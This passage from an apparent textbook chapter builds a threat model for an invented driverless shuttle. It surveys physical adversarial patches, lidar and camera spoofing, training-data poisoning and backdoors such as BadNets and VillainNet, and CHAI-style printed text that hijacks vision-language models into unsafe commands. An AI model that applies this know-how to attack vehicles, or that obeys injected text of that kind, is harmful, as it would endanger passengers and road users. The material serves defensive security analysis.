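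The decision is less clear for an attacker who uses a patch to hide a stop sign from the shuttles, but the team should include this attacker. The attacker could learn the model from a scrapped unit, and a missed sign could kill a cyclist. In the earlier attack tree, a patch costs €200, while removing or covering the sign costs €50. An attacker might still choose the patch because other drivers would notice a missing sign, and the city might replace it within hours. A patch that people mistake for an ordinary sticker could remain for weeks and affect only the shuttles.

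Studying a scrapped unit gives an attacker white-box knowledge but no extra access, so the test should limit that attacker to changes on the face of a real sign. The team should report the result as the worst case for that attacker and should not use it to claim how often such attacks will happen.

For models that fail the rule, it is enough to consider a black-box or grey-box attacker. If the maker used a model to forecast passenger numbers, for example, a wrong forecast would lead to crowded shuttles but not to a collision.

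### How AI assistance changes the table

Each profile assumes a level of skill, and AI tools may reduce the skill an attack requires. Louay Abdelkader, a product director at QNX, which sells software for vehicles, told Hong that attackers once needed a lot of time and expertise to find and exploit vulnerabilities, and that AI has greatly shortened the work. He offers no measurements, and his company benefits when carmakers spend more on security. The claim is still plausible for the parts of an attack that consist of reading and writing code.

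On the shuttle, those parts mostly concern the map server, the operator's link and the driving software. An AI tool might also help a novice run published code for designing adversarial patches. The novice would still need the shuttle's model or a close substitute, and would have to attach the patch to a sign in public without attracting attention.

Evaluations of AI systems' hacking ability typically test them on computers and simulated networks. A high score is a good reason to lower the assumed difficulty of breaking into the map server. It provides little evidence about whether the same system could design a patch that works on a wet sign from 31 metres away, or whether the shuttle would then enter the junction.

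AI assistance could change which attack in the tree is cheapest. Without it, the cheapest is covering the sign and falsifying the satellite position, for €5,050. Suppose AI assistance cuts the cost of altering a map update, taking over the operator's link and installing altered driving software by 90%, and leaves every other cost unchanged. Taking over the link would then be the cheapest attack, at €3,000 instead of €30,000. Covering the sign and altering the map together would cost €4,050, because somebody would still have to go to the sign.

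The link becomes the cheapest target once the saving exceeds about 83%. Nobody can estimate the real saving that precisely, so the team should assume that a thief with moderate skills could attack the link and protect it accordingly. During the roadworks, covering the temporary sign is still the cheapest attack, with or without AI assistance.

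## Attacks through the road scene and the sensors

An attacker needs no password or knowledge of machine learning to cover the temporary sign. The shuttle's physical attack surface includes everything that sends or reflects light, radio waves or sound towards its sensors, as well as the sensors' lenses and covers. An attacker can alter a sign days before the shuttle arrives, but can shine a light at the camera only while the shuttle is in view, and has to touch the vehicle to put tape over a lens.

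### Why an attack found on a computer may fail on the street

Many published attacks begin with an image file, in which software can change any pixel. An attacker at the roadside can change only physical objects, and printing, distance, angle and lighting all affect what the camera records.

Printers cannot reproduce every colour a screen displays, so researchers often limit attack patterns to printable colours. The attack in *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025), which targets distance estimates from paired cameras, worked slightly better without this limit. A purely digital test can therefore make an attack look stronger than it would be in print.

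The camera captures less detail of a sign the farther away it is. Suppose a stop sign 75 cm wide spans 75 pixels in the shuttle's camera image at 10 metres. At 31 metres, where the shuttle has to start braking, the sign spans only 24 pixels. A printed detail 2 cm across covers two pixels at 10 metres but only about two-thirds of a pixel at 31 metres, so its colour blends into the colours around it. A finely detailed pattern may therefore start to affect how the shuttle reads the sign only after the shuttle has already read it correctly and begun to slow down.

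A sign also looks narrower from the side, and low sun, shade or rain changes its colours. Researchers usually deal with this through expectation over transformation, a method that searches for one pattern that works across many simulated views. Instead of a change δ that makes the model wrong about a single image *x*, they look for the δ that maximises

average over *t* of *L*( *f*(*t*(*x* + δ)), *y* )

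Here *t* is one simulated combination of distance, angle and lighting, *y* is the correct label, and *L* grows as the model's output moves further from *y*. The pattern may still fail in conditions that the simulation left out. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a review, explains that a patch works less reliably when the vehicle and the target are moving and far apart, because the view keeps changing while the patch stays the same. It adds that earlier work succeeded in these conditions by using expectation over transformation.

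If one printed patch fails to mislead a system, that is weak evidence that the system is safe. In *DepthVanish* (2025), repeated textures that misled distance estimates in digital tests performed poorly as physical patches. Adding regular gaps between the textures made the patches much more effective, and they then misled a commercial Intel depth camera. A team that tested only the first version could have wrongly concluded that the camera was safe.

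### Altered signs and road surfaces

An attacker needs a few minutes beside a sign or stretch of road to alter it and put the camera models at risk. Gupta and Passerone describe altered stop signs that a detector consistently reported as other objects under physical conditions. They also describe patches of retroreflective material, which sends light back towards its source. These patches are inconspicuous by day but mislead sign-reading models when headlights shine on them at night. The shuttle runs until 10 pm, so after dark it could encounter a patch that a city worker missed when inspecting the signs at noon.

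A patch that hides a sign fails if the map records the stop, and the attack ends when somebody cleans or replaces the sign.

Other attacks place patterns on the road itself. Gupta and Passerone cite patterns resembling dirt that made a lane-centring system steer to the left. The shuttle has no model that reads lane markings, so this attack would not work on it. They also cite a more relevant attack, in which posters that blended into the road surface made camera-based detectors report objects that did not exist. The shuttle might brake hard for a pedestrian who isn't there, and a standing passenger could fall. Its lidar would measure flat tarmac at that spot, but this helps only if the planner does not brake for the camera's report alone.

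### Stripes and stereo depth

A stereo camera uses two cameras mounted side by side to estimate distance. Software finds the same point in both images and measures its sideways shift between them, called the disparity. The distance is *Z* = *fB*/*d*, where *f* is the focal length in pixels, *B* is the spacing between the cameras and *d* is the disparity.

One example is a pair of cameras with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a spacing of 0.3 metres, which *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) describes as common in automated vehicles. For these cameras, a panel 15 metres away has a disparity of 20 pixels. If the panel has vertical stripes that repeat every 7.5 cm, the pattern repeats every 5 pixels at that distance. Because neighbouring stripes look alike, the software may match the wrong pair. A disparity of 25 pixels would put the panel at 12 metres,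 and one of 15 pixels would put it at 20 metres. A vehicle might brake unnecessarily in the first case and too late in the second.

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports a study of this weakness, led by the computer scientist Sara Rampazzi with two universities in Japan. The researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An automated vehicle's perception system registered part of it as closer than it was, by enough to trigger a response such as braking. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, algorithms and AI models, and a small pattern in the right place could be enough. The release gives no success rates, speeds or distances, so it is evidence that the attack is possible, but it doesn't show how reliably the attack works. The researchers will present the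 study in November 2026 at ACM CCS, a computer-security conference.

Rampazzi points out that the error can also happen without an attacker, for example when a vehicle approaches a striped fence. Her team changed conventional depth software to recognise repeated patterns and avoid choosing the wrong distance, and modified AI models to respond differently to such patterns. These changes should help with both fences and attacks, whereas training on more examples might protect only against patterns similar to those examples.

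Printed patterns have also had some demanding tests. In *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation*, a ground vehicle with cameras 1.8 metres above the ground approached printed patches and stopped 2 metres away, recording about 144 pairs of images per test, which shows whether a pattern keeps working as the distance changes. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* also tests its attack on Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving platform, and reports that the attack remained stable in rain and fog. In the paper's simulation, a pattern on a model of a person made the person blend into the background of the distance map.

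None of these attacks applies to the shuttle, which has only one front camera.

### CHAI and printed words as commands

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text. If its answer is a driving command, words in the camera's view may influence that command. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) redirected vehicles this way with printed signs. The name stands for "command hijacking against embodied AI". Embodied AI is AI that controls a machine such as a car or drone.

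The attacker in this threat model cannot touch the vehicle or break into its computers. They know the instructions that the developer gave the model and can send it queries in advance, but they don't know its parameters. Because they can't predict exactly what the camera will record, they use software to search for wording and colours that work across many images. A sign with the word "Proceed" did not make the model drive on while pedestrians were crossing, but the same word in different colours did.

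Burbano and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open-weight InternVL2.5 8B on three tasks. For driving, they used DriveLM, which prompts a model with a series of questions about camera images and then chooses an action. For landing, a drone had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one. For aerial tracking, drone software called CloudTrack searched for a police car, and the attacker put words on a different car.

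The paper's introduction gives success rates of 81.8% for driving, 68.1% for drone landing and 95.5% for aerial tracking. Its results table has the same figure for driving, but with GPT-4o it lists 72.8% for landing and 92.0% for tracking, so the introduction's figures for those two tasks are best treated as approximate. These rates come from images that the researchers used to design the signs. The table below shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted on new images and in tests with a miniature car.

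| Test | GPT-4o, no attack | GPT-4o, with attack | InternVL, no attack | InternVL, with attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, new images | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Drone landing, new images | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Aerial tracking, new images | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Miniature car, sign on another vehicle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Miniature car, separate sign | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

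The columns without an attack matter because InternVL often gave the attacker's answer anyway. In driving, the sign raised the rate of that answer by about 80 percentage points for GPT-4o but only 18 for InternVL. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's higher rates to its better text recognition. Models that read text better may therefore be easier to hijack, though both models date from 2024 and newer ones may behave differently.

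Burbano and colleagues used still photographs from a public collection for the driving images, so an attack counted as successful if the model chose the wrong action, even though no car moved. The miniature car recorded printed signs with its own camera under varying light. In one case GPT-4o's output included a warning that the car could collide if it moved forward, followed by an instruction to proceed because of the sign. In a separate flight simulation, a sign reading "Safe to land" diverted a drone to a hazardous roof in 92% of runs. None of the tests used a production car.

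In the landing task, an ordinary adversarial patch covering 5.5% of the image succeeded 10% of the time, and one covering 64% succeeded 40% of the time. The comparison with CHAI is rough because the patches targeted a third model, LLaVA, but it suggests that a team can't assume a vision-language model is safe just because it resists patches.

A system that ignored all text would defeat CHAI, but it would also ignore a road worker's handwritten sign. Burbano and colleagues argue that the system must instead judge whether an instruction suits the surroundings and the task. The shuttle avoids the problem because its sign-reading model can report only known types of road sign, so the shuttle cannot take a poster reading "Proceed" as a command. The team would have to reconsider this attack if the maker added a vision-language model, even one that only advised the remote operator on whether to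 let the shuttle proceed.

### Shaped and placed objects

Placing an object on or beside the road can take seconds. Gupta and Passerone cite an experiment in which detection models classified 3D-printed shapes as vehicles. This error could make the shuttle stop for a car that isn't there. An attacker could also stop the shuttle with a traffic cone, so the more important threat is an object that the shuttle fails to detect.

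Designers often rely on cameras and lidar to check each other, assuming that an attacker cannot fool both at once. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) challenged this assumption with solid objects whose shapes mislead both sensors' models. The shuttle could hit such an object in its lane at full speed. Robophilosophy's *Malicious Attacks Against Autonomous Vehicles* quotes the abstract of another study, in which two small objects continuously hid a vehicle from the camera, lidar and radar of a real test vehicle. The second result is more worrying for other road users, because the hidden vehicle may have people in it.

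Mirrors are a cheaper way to mislead lidar. *Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) describes mirror attacks that need no false laser pulses. A mirror can direct the lidar's pulses away, so that the lidar measures nothing where the mirror stands, or make a reflected object appear somewhere else. Another attack uses the gap that an object normally leaves behind it in lidar data. In *Invisible but Detected*, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues (2025) created artificial gaps that made detection models report an object.

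A mirror's effect depends on its angle to the lidar, which changes as the shuttle approaches. The camera may also detect what the lidar misses, unless the object misleads both.

### Light aimed at cameras

An attacker can shine light at a sign or directly into a camera from a distance. In a test cited by Gupta and Passerone, a round mirror reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and the model read it as 80. This error would not make the shuttle drive at 80 km/h, because its planner enforces a limit of 40. But if the model misread a 20 km/h sign on the route as 40, the planner's limit would not stop the shuttle from driving at 40.

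Many cameras record an image row by row, so flickering LEDs can add coloured stripes to a picture of a sign while people see ordinary light. Infrared light is also invisible to people, though a filter in the camera can block most of it. In other experiments, electronic displays showed false pedestrians or speed limits, which could make a vehicle brake suddenly or go too fast.

Simply blinding a camera requires less precision. *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors* demonstrated this in a laboratory in 2015, using hardware that cost less than $60. However, *Sensor Data Validation and Driving Safety in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) notes that the light's power must rise exponentially with distance and that the surrounding light affects the result. Aiming is also difficult. According to *Blinded by the Beam* (Solanki, Amiri and colleagues, 2026), earlier laser attacks on cameras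 needed constant adjustment, which made them hard to use in real time.

A camera that records only white should trigger the shuttle's fallback, but a faint stripe that makes the shuttle misread one sign would not. The team should test both, since the fallback could strand passengers and the misread sign could cause a collision.

### False lidar and radar returns, and sound

A lidar calculates the distance to an object by multiplying each pulse's round-trip time by the speed of light and halving the result. If an attacker's false pulse arrives 100 nanoseconds before the real one, the object appears 15 metres closer than it is. *Sensor Data Validation and Driving Safety in Autonomous Driving Systems* explains that the attacker must know the lidar's laser frequency and the timing of its pulses in advance. The attacker also needs a clear line of sight to the sensor, so the attack could end when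 the vehicle turns a corner.

False lidar pulses can make a nonexistent obstacle appear, hide a real one, delay perception or mislead localisation. *An Anomaly Behavior Analysis Framework for Securing Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2023) cites a 75% success rate against Baidu Apollo's lidar perception. Laser Focus World's *LiDAR sensors have fixable security vulnerability* describes an attack by American and Japanese researchers that made lidar sensors delete data about pedestrians and obstacles. The researchers also offered fixes, so the version of the lidar and its software matters.

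In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) showed that combining camera and lidar data can defeat a simple attack by filtering out false lidar objects that do not match the camera image. They then designed a frustum attack, which places false lidar points in the same direction as a real object but at a different distance. These points can pass the camera check because the camera does detect an object in that direction, and a single image is a poor guide to its distance. The researchers' tests included five models that combined camera and lidar data.

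*The Next Frontier in AV Security* (2026) simulates an attack that combines infrared light for the camera with false pulses for the lidar. The simulation shows what might happen if both signals matched, but not whether someone could keep them aligned on a moving shuttle.

Radar measures distance and speed with radio waves, and ultrasonic sensors measure short distances with sound. *An Anomaly Behavior Analysis Framework for Securing Autonomous Vehicle Perception* cites experiments on a Tesla Model S in which researchers jammed both kinds of sensor and sent them false signals. The attacker needs a suitable transmitter near the vehicle, and can use it to suppress a real warning by jamming the sensor or to trigger a false one by sending a fake echo. Ultrasonic sensors usually work over only a few metres, so attacks on them matter mainly during parking and other slow manoeuvres.

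The invented shuttle has no radar or ultrasonic sensors. Sound could still matter if it shook the camera, and the Geneva team listed sound as a threat to image processing. The shuttle's engineers could test this on a workbench before deciding whether anyone could do it from the kerb.

### Films, tape and scratches on the sensors

An attacker who can touch the shuttle can alter the sensor instead of the scene. He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* that stickers and extra optics on a camera create consistent artefacts in its images, and they study scratches as another way to produce an error. Unlike a patch on a sign, which affects every shuttle that passes it, a film on a lens affects one shuttle along its whole route.

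In August 2026, researchers from Munich presented *Perspective-Shift Attacks Against Optical Perception Sensors* at the USENIX VehicleSec conference. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, explains that the attacker places a specific tape over the lidar or camera. The paper's title suggests that the tape changes the direction from which light seems to arrive. Laskov gives no measurements, but if the tape bent the light by one degree, an object 31 metres away would appear about 54 cm to one side. A cyclist at the edge of the shuttle's path could then seem to be outside it.

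Tape on the lidar could also disturb localisation. Both sensors are on the outside of the vehicle, where someone could reach them when the shuttle stops for passengers. A technician could remove tape during a morning inspection, but tape applied at noon might go unnoticed. Scratches are harder to undo, and a technician may mistake them for wear. Software could compare object positions in the camera and lidar data, which should reveal a shift in one sensor but might not reveal the same shift in both.

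### Which surfaces belong in the shuttle's threat model

A physical surface belongs in the threat model if an adversary listed in the team's table could reach it for long enough, one of the shuttle's components relies on it, and the resulting error could cause a harm the threat model covers. The team should exclude a surface because of weather, distance or another sensor only if it has evidence that that factor would defeat the attack throughout the operational design domain. Without that evidence, it should include the surface and test it.

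| Surface | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Signs | Include | Anyone can reach them, and the map may lack a temporary sign |
| Road surface | Include posters, exclude lane patterns | A false pedestrian could cause hard braking, but no model reads lane markings |
| Objects and mirrors beside the road | Include | The shuttle could hit an obstacle that it fails to detect |
| Light on signs or the camera | Include | A subtle change would not trigger the fallback |
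| False lidar pulses | Include for competitors and states | The attack needs knowledge of the lidar and special equipment |
| Lens and lidar cover | Include | People can touch both at passenger stops |
| Stereo depth patterns | Exclude | The shuttle has one front camera |
| Text commands | Exclude | No vision-language model influences the driving |
| Radar and ultrasonic sensors | Exclude | The shuttle has neither |
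| Sound aimed at the camera | Include until tested | The team does not know whether sound could blur the images |

The team should apply the rule to combinations of surfaces as well as to single ones. For example, if the same person can tape over both the camera and the lidar during one stop, the team can't dismiss tape on the camera by assuming that the lidar would still detect a cyclist.

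## Attacks through training data, software and connections

An attacker can also make the shuttle fail to detect a cyclist without touching its sensors or anything in their range. Even from another country, an attacker may be able to tamper with the images used to train the shuttle's models, the software that runs them or the messages the vehicle receives from outside.

Research on driverless vehicles long neglected attacks through training data, software and connections. In their 2022 survey, Shen and colleagues counted 54 attacks, of which only six (11.1%) used these routes. The share was 53.8% in research on drones and 52.9% in research on speech and speaker recognition. Many of the attacks in those fields exploited communication channels, such as a drone's link to its ground station. Designers of driverless vehicles mostly want them to be able to drive using only onboard sensors, which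 may have made connections look less important.

Researchers probably also chose attacks that were convenient to study. Half of the attacks in the survey altered the surface of an object, a natural next step for researchers who had already altered images on a computer. University researchers can also print a sticker without permission, but they need a company's consent to attack its map server. The 11.1% figure is therefore weak evidence of which route a real attacker would prefer.

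### How poisoning and backdoors work

Crude poisoning makes a model worse in general. If someone labels thousands of stop signs as speed-limit signs, the model will misread many stop signs, and an ordinary test will probably reveal the problem. An attacker plants a backdoor by mislabelling only signs that carry the trigger, so the model still passes tests on signs without it.

*BadNets* (2017) describes the classic experiment, in which a developer pays someone else to train a sign-reading model and the trainer makes it misread stop signs that carry a trigger. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed at the bottom of the sign. With each trigger, the model read more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs.

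These results come from images, and distance could weaken the attack on a road. A Post-it note is about 7.6 cm wide, so it would span only two or three pixels in the shuttle's camera image at 31 metres.

Later work uses triggers that can't be found by inspecting signs. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks Against Offline RL Agents*, from 2025, describes a backdoor in end-to-end driving models that is triggered by how other vehicles move. An attacker would only have to drive nearby in the chosen pattern, and a recording of the attack might look like ordinary traffic.

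Checking labels doesn't always reveal poisoned training data. In a "clean-label" attack, every label in the poisoned data is correct, and the attacker alters only the examples themselves. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, cites a clean-label backdoor in a model that predicts the paths of road users.

Backdoors can also affect the controllers that carry out the last step of driving, turning errors in speed or position into commands. *BADControl*, from 2026, tests backdoors in two standard types of controller. With the backdoor, the crash rate in an adaptive cruise control scenario was 100%, and in a lane-keeping scenario the vehicle steered 62% into the opposing lane. Both figures were 0% without it. An existing tool that searches for dangerous failures in automated vehicles found only one crash, so a team's normal safety tests may not reveal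 a backdoor.

### Who can tamper at each stage

The table follows the shuttle's models from the first images to the recordings that train their successors.

| Stage | Who has access | What they could change | What evidence might remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Data suppliers, depot technicians | Images, or which images the maker receives | Files that differ from the original recordings |
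| Labelling | Labelling contractors | The label on a sign or cyclist | An edit history, or disagreement between two labellers |
| Training | Engineers, intruders on the training servers | Data, training code or the finished model | Server logs, or code that differs from the reviewed version |
| Third-party models and libraries | Their developers and the sites that host them | Model parameters or program code | Often very little, since the maker may never have had a clean copy |
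| Updates | Release engineers, depot technicians, anyone with the signing key | The model or driving software on every shuttle | A file that differs from the approved version |
| Fleet data for retraining | Anyone on the route, anyone who controls a shuttle | Images in the next training set | The altered object in the stored footage |

Much of this evidence exists only if the maker prepares for it. The maker can record a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from a file, for each dataset and model, then check it at every later stage. Altering a file will almost certainly change its fingerprint, but the check can't detect poisoning that happened before the maker recorded the fingerprint. The report *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, which Dede, Naydenov and colleagues wrote for two EU bodies, recommends checking data and models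 throughout their lives because both change after the first assessment.

Dede and colleagues also count pretrained models from other companies as part of the automotive supply chain. If the shuttle's maker buys a model and trains it further on local signs, a backdoor in the original may survive. The maker could ask the supplier for its training records, but a dishonest supplier could falsify them, so the maker also needs to test the model.

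Software libraries create a more familiar risk. *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) examined 854 machine-learning code repositories and found that TensorFlow, which developers use to build models, and OpenCV, which processes images, were among those with the most vulnerabilities. The most common were denial of service and buffer overflow, in which a program writes beyond the memory reserved for it. A buffer overflow can sometimes let an attacker run their own code. Popular libraries receive more scrutiny, so having more known flaws doesn't prove that they are less safe than obscure ones.

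Passers-by can affect the training data by altering a sign, because the fleet's recordings are used for training. The shuttle's camera takes about 28 images in the last 31 metres before a sign, even if the shuttle doesn't slow down. With 96 passes a day, one altered sign could appear in almost 2,700 new images daily.

Whether those images do harm depends on who labels them. A person would probably label a stop sign with a sticker as a stop sign, which would teach the next model to ignore the sticker. If the maker lets the current model label the images to save money, and the sticker fools that model, retraining could reinforce the mistake. The maker should therefore have people label a sample of the signs and compare the labels with the map.

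Some fleets may use federated learning, in which each vehicle trains its own copy of a model and sends a central server only the changes to that model. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues warn that one compromised vehicle could send harmful changes, and that privacy protections can make that vehicle harder to identify. The shuttle sends recordings instead, so its maker can at least inspect the training data.

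### VillainNet

A SuperNet is a large neural network that contains many smaller subnetworks with shared parameters. A vehicle's computer activates one subnetwork at a time to suit the conditions. A car driving slowly in a storm could use a slow but accurate subnetwork, then switch to a faster, less accurate one in sunshine. *VillainNet* (Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues, 2025) confined a backdoor largely to one chosen subnetwork among as many as 10^19.

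The shared parameters make this difficult. When the researchers trained one subnetwork on poisoned images in the ordinary way, the backdoor spread to many others, so a defender could have found it by testing almost any of them. Their method strengthens the backdoor in the target subnetwork and trains other subnetworks to answer correctly, giving more weight to those that least resemble the target. A red square on a sign could then fool the car in a storm but not in sunshine.

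The attacker needs a lot of access. They must know the SuperNet's design and the rules by which the vehicle selects a subnetwork, and Oygenblik and colleagues expect them to learn both through reverse engineering. They must also influence training, by publishing a tampered SuperNet that the developer adopts, working inside the company or infecting its training servers. Someone at the roadside without this access couldn't plant the backdoor, but they could display the trigger for an attacker who had planted it.

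The paper gives a success rate of about 99% when the trigger appears and the target subnetwork is active. On traffic signs, the rate ranged from 75.0% to 99.6% depending on the target. The poisoned subnetworks still classified 94% to 96% of ordinary signs correctly. In the other subnetworks used for comparison, the trigger worked at most 17% of the time and usually less than 7%.

A defender would have to test 66 subnetworks on average to find one that revealed the attack, compared with one subnetwork for an ordinary backdoor. The claim that detection takes 66 times as much computation comes from this comparison. The average covers 12 versions of the attack. Each took between 15 and 250 tests to detect, and half took about 30 or fewer.

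Detecting the attack could take more work in practice. If one subnetwork in 66 reveals the attack, a defender needs nearly 200 random tests for a 95% chance of finding one. The researchers also identified the revealing subnetworks by testing them with the trigger, which a real defender wouldn't know.

A vehicle doesn't need 10^19 subnetworks, though. If engineers allow it to use only five, they can test all five and block the rest. They would still need a way to search each one for an unknown trigger, but the attacker would have far fewer subnetworks to hide it in.

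The VillainNet experiments tested image classifiers and no vehicle, so they don't support the claim in Georgia Tech's *Researchers Warn AI ‘Blind Spot’ Could Allow Attackers to Hijack Self-Driving Vehicles* that VillainNet gives attackers control of the targeted vehicle. The invented shuttle doesn't use a SuperNet, so its team can exclude VillainNet for now but must still consider ordinary backdoors.

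### False inputs to prediction and planning

Prediction and planning work mainly from object lists, positions and maps, so an attacker who can alter this information doesn't need to fool a camera. In their survey, Shen and colleagues found no attack that targeted either component directly. They name map updates and remote operation as channels that deserve more study.

If the map shows a closed lane as open, the prediction software may expect a car to continue along it, and the planner may steer the shuttle into it. A digital signature prevents an outsider from altering a map update on its way to the shuttle, but it doesn't show that the map is accurate. The city reports roadworks to the mapmaker by email, so a forged email could put a false entry into a correctly signed update. The email would remain as evidence, but phoning the city to confirm each change before making it could prevent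 the attack.

Shen and colleagues describe how a Waymo vehicle updates its map when it detects roadworks and shares the change in real time with the operations centre and the rest of the fleet. The same system on the shuttle would close the two-day gap that makes the attack on the cyclist's junction possible. But it would also leave less time to catch a false report, and an attacker who fooled one vehicle could spread false map data to the others.

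The remote operator's link carries video from the shuttle and commands back to it. An attacker who can forge commands could tell a waiting shuttle to proceed, while one who can alter the video could trick the real operator into giving that order. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues describe a comparable attack on a drone that sends camera images to a controller over Wi-Fi. Someone who controls the Wi-Fi link could alter the images slightly and cause the controller to send back the wrong speed. If an attacker altered the shuttle's video, the log would contain a genuine command from an authorised person, so investigators would also need the video as the operator saw it.

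An attacker can make a genuine command dangerous by delaying it. An operator may see an empty junction and let the shuttle proceed, but if the attacker holds the message for five seconds, a cyclist could be crossing when it arrives. Each permission should therefore expire quickly, and the shuttle should still check for obstacles before it moves.

Vehicle-to-vehicle messages are short radio broadcasts in which a vehicle reports its position, speed and braking. A signature can show that a certified radio sent the message, but an attacker could take such a radio from a scrapped car and feed it false data. A false report of a car braking hard just ahead might make the receiving vehicle brake and injure a standing passenger. A false message that an approaching van was giving way would be worse if the planner relied on it and the vehicle pulled out in front of the van. Using messages only as a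 reason for more caution prevents the second error, but false messages could still make the vehicle brake. The shuttle receives no such messages, so its team can exclude this channel until the maker adds it.

Compromised onboard software gives an attacker the most direct route. Some driving systems, including Autoware and early versions of Baidu Apollo, connect their components through the Robot Operating System (ROS), which passes messages between programs. Shen and colleagues say that a compromised ROS program could send false messages straight to the prediction or planning components. A false message can report a pedestrian who appears from nowhere or a cyclist who jumps ten metres sideways, whereas someone who uses a real car to mislead the prediction software has to move it at a believable speed along an unbroken path.

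The planner could reject impossible movements like these, but a careful attacker would report plausible ones. The components should also authenticate each other's messages and accept only those they need. The planner, for example, does not need reports of pedestrians from the program that controls the passenger display.

An intruder could also change the model itself. *Subnet Replacement* (2021) describes a way to plant a backdoor after deployment by changing parameters in the computer's memory. The attacker must know the model's architecture but not the values of its parameters. If the shuttle checks the model file only at startup, it could miss a later change in memory, and a restart might erase the evidence. Checking the running model repeatedly would help, unless the intruder could disable the checks.

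### Model theft

Stealing a model does not directly injure anyone, but it can turn a black-box attacker into a white-box one. Even if encryption protects the parameters in a scrapped shuttle, an attacker can submit images, record the outputs and train a substitute model, as Tidjon and Khomh describe, then use it to prepare a transfer attack. At ten images a second, an attacker with the unit on a workbench could make 864,000 queries a day, compared with 96 for an attacker at the kerb.

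There is some evidence that reverse-engineering a vehicle's software helps people find weaknesses in its AI. Dede and colleagues describe how researchers at Tencent's Keen Security Lab reverse-engineered a Tesla and found several weaknesses in its perception. For instance, stickers on the road could make the car detect false lanes, though the researchers had not shown this in real driving.

One theft may affect more than one version of a model, or even more than one company. *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems* (Chen and Babar, 2022) cites a study of Android apps built on TensorFlow Lite, a machine-learning library for small devices. More than 87% of the apps were structurally similar, and an attack succeeded against all ten apps the study treated as representative. Phone apps are only a rough guide to vehicles, but if the shuttle's next model comes from the same pretrained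 base, an adversarial patch designed for the old model may still work.

Theft also leaves little evidence, because the original stays where it was. The maker may notice a missing computer or an unusual download, but it won't see the queries someone makes on a workbench. The maker should therefore record every unit that leaves service and erase the models before disposal. If a unit disappears, the team should assume that an attacker has the model and review every threat it rated as difficult to carry out because the model was secret.

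## How the threats differ for trains, ships and aircraft

A team securing a train, ship or aircraft can use the shuttle team's method, but it can't copy the shuttle's threat model. Many entries in that model depend on a 31-metre stopping distance, a public street, and a vehicle that is usually safe once it stops.

The table compares the shuttle with typical examples of the other modes. The train is assumed to travel at 100 km/h and brake steadily at 0.7 m/s². Its stopping distance is *v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is the speed in metres per second and *a* is the deceleration, which gives 27.8²/1.4, or about 550 metres.

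| | City shuttle | Driverless train | Uncrewed vessel | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking distance | 31 m at 40 km/h | About 550 m at 100 km/h | Tens of metres for a small boat, kilometres for a large ship | A few metres in slow taxiing, but it cannot stop in flight |
| Safe fallback | Stop in the lane | Stop, preferably outside tunnels | Hold position, if there is room and power | Abandon the landing and try again |
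| Who controls the surroundings | The city, but anyone can enter | The railway, except at level crossings | The port near shore, nobody at sea | The airport, but not the land under the approach |
| Human supervision | One remote operator for four shuttles | A control centre | A remote operator, while the link works | Pilots on board |
| Who can get near the sensors | Passengers and passers-by | Depot staff, people on platforms | Port workers, people in other boats | Airport and maintenance staff |

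The threat models differ most because of what each vehicle can fall back on when a system fails. An attack that only stops the shuttle is usually a nuisance. A boat without power still moves with the tide and wind, and an aircraft has to keep flying until it can land, so an attack that only disables a system can endanger lives on either.

### Obstacle detection on a driverless train

Suppose a driverless train uses a front camera and a detection model to look for people, fallen trees and cars on the track. The signalling system keeps trains apart, so the model doesn't have to. An attacker can learn the train's route from a map and its times from the timetable. The train also cannot steer around an obstacle.

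Because a train needs a long distance to brake, detecting an obstacle late can still lead to a collision. If the model first detects a car on a level crossing at 300 metres instead of 550, the train will still be travelling at about 68 km/h when it hits the car. An attack that hides the car can therefore succeed even if the model detects the car correctly throughout the last 300 metres.

Distance also makes the attacker's job harder. In the shuttle's camera, a car 1.8 metres wide would span only about three pixels at 550 metres, so the train needs a camera with a much narrower view. Any pattern on the car would shrink in the same proportion. The error would also have to last the nine seconds the train takes to cover those 250 metres, or about 90 images at ten a second.

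Other sensors could help, but *SynRailObs* (2025) explains that lidar and radar cost more than cameras, which has slowed their adoption on railways. A train with only cameras has no second kind of sensor to catch what they miss. *RailVQA* (2026) criticises research on rail perception for often failing to connect what the camera sees with the physical limits on a train's movement. For example, a test that counts detection at 300 metres as a success would not reveal the collision described above.

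An attacker could also make the train stop for an obstacle that isn't there. The trains behind it would have to stop too, and passengers stuck in a tunnel might climb out onto the track. But anyone who can reach the line can stop a train with a real object, or cause a collision by putting the object just beyond a bend, where no onboard sensor would detect it in time.

Many attacks on a train's perception therefore give the attacker little advantage over a simpler method. The team should concentrate on attacks that don't require a visit to the track or that affect many trains, such as poisoned training data or a tampered software update.

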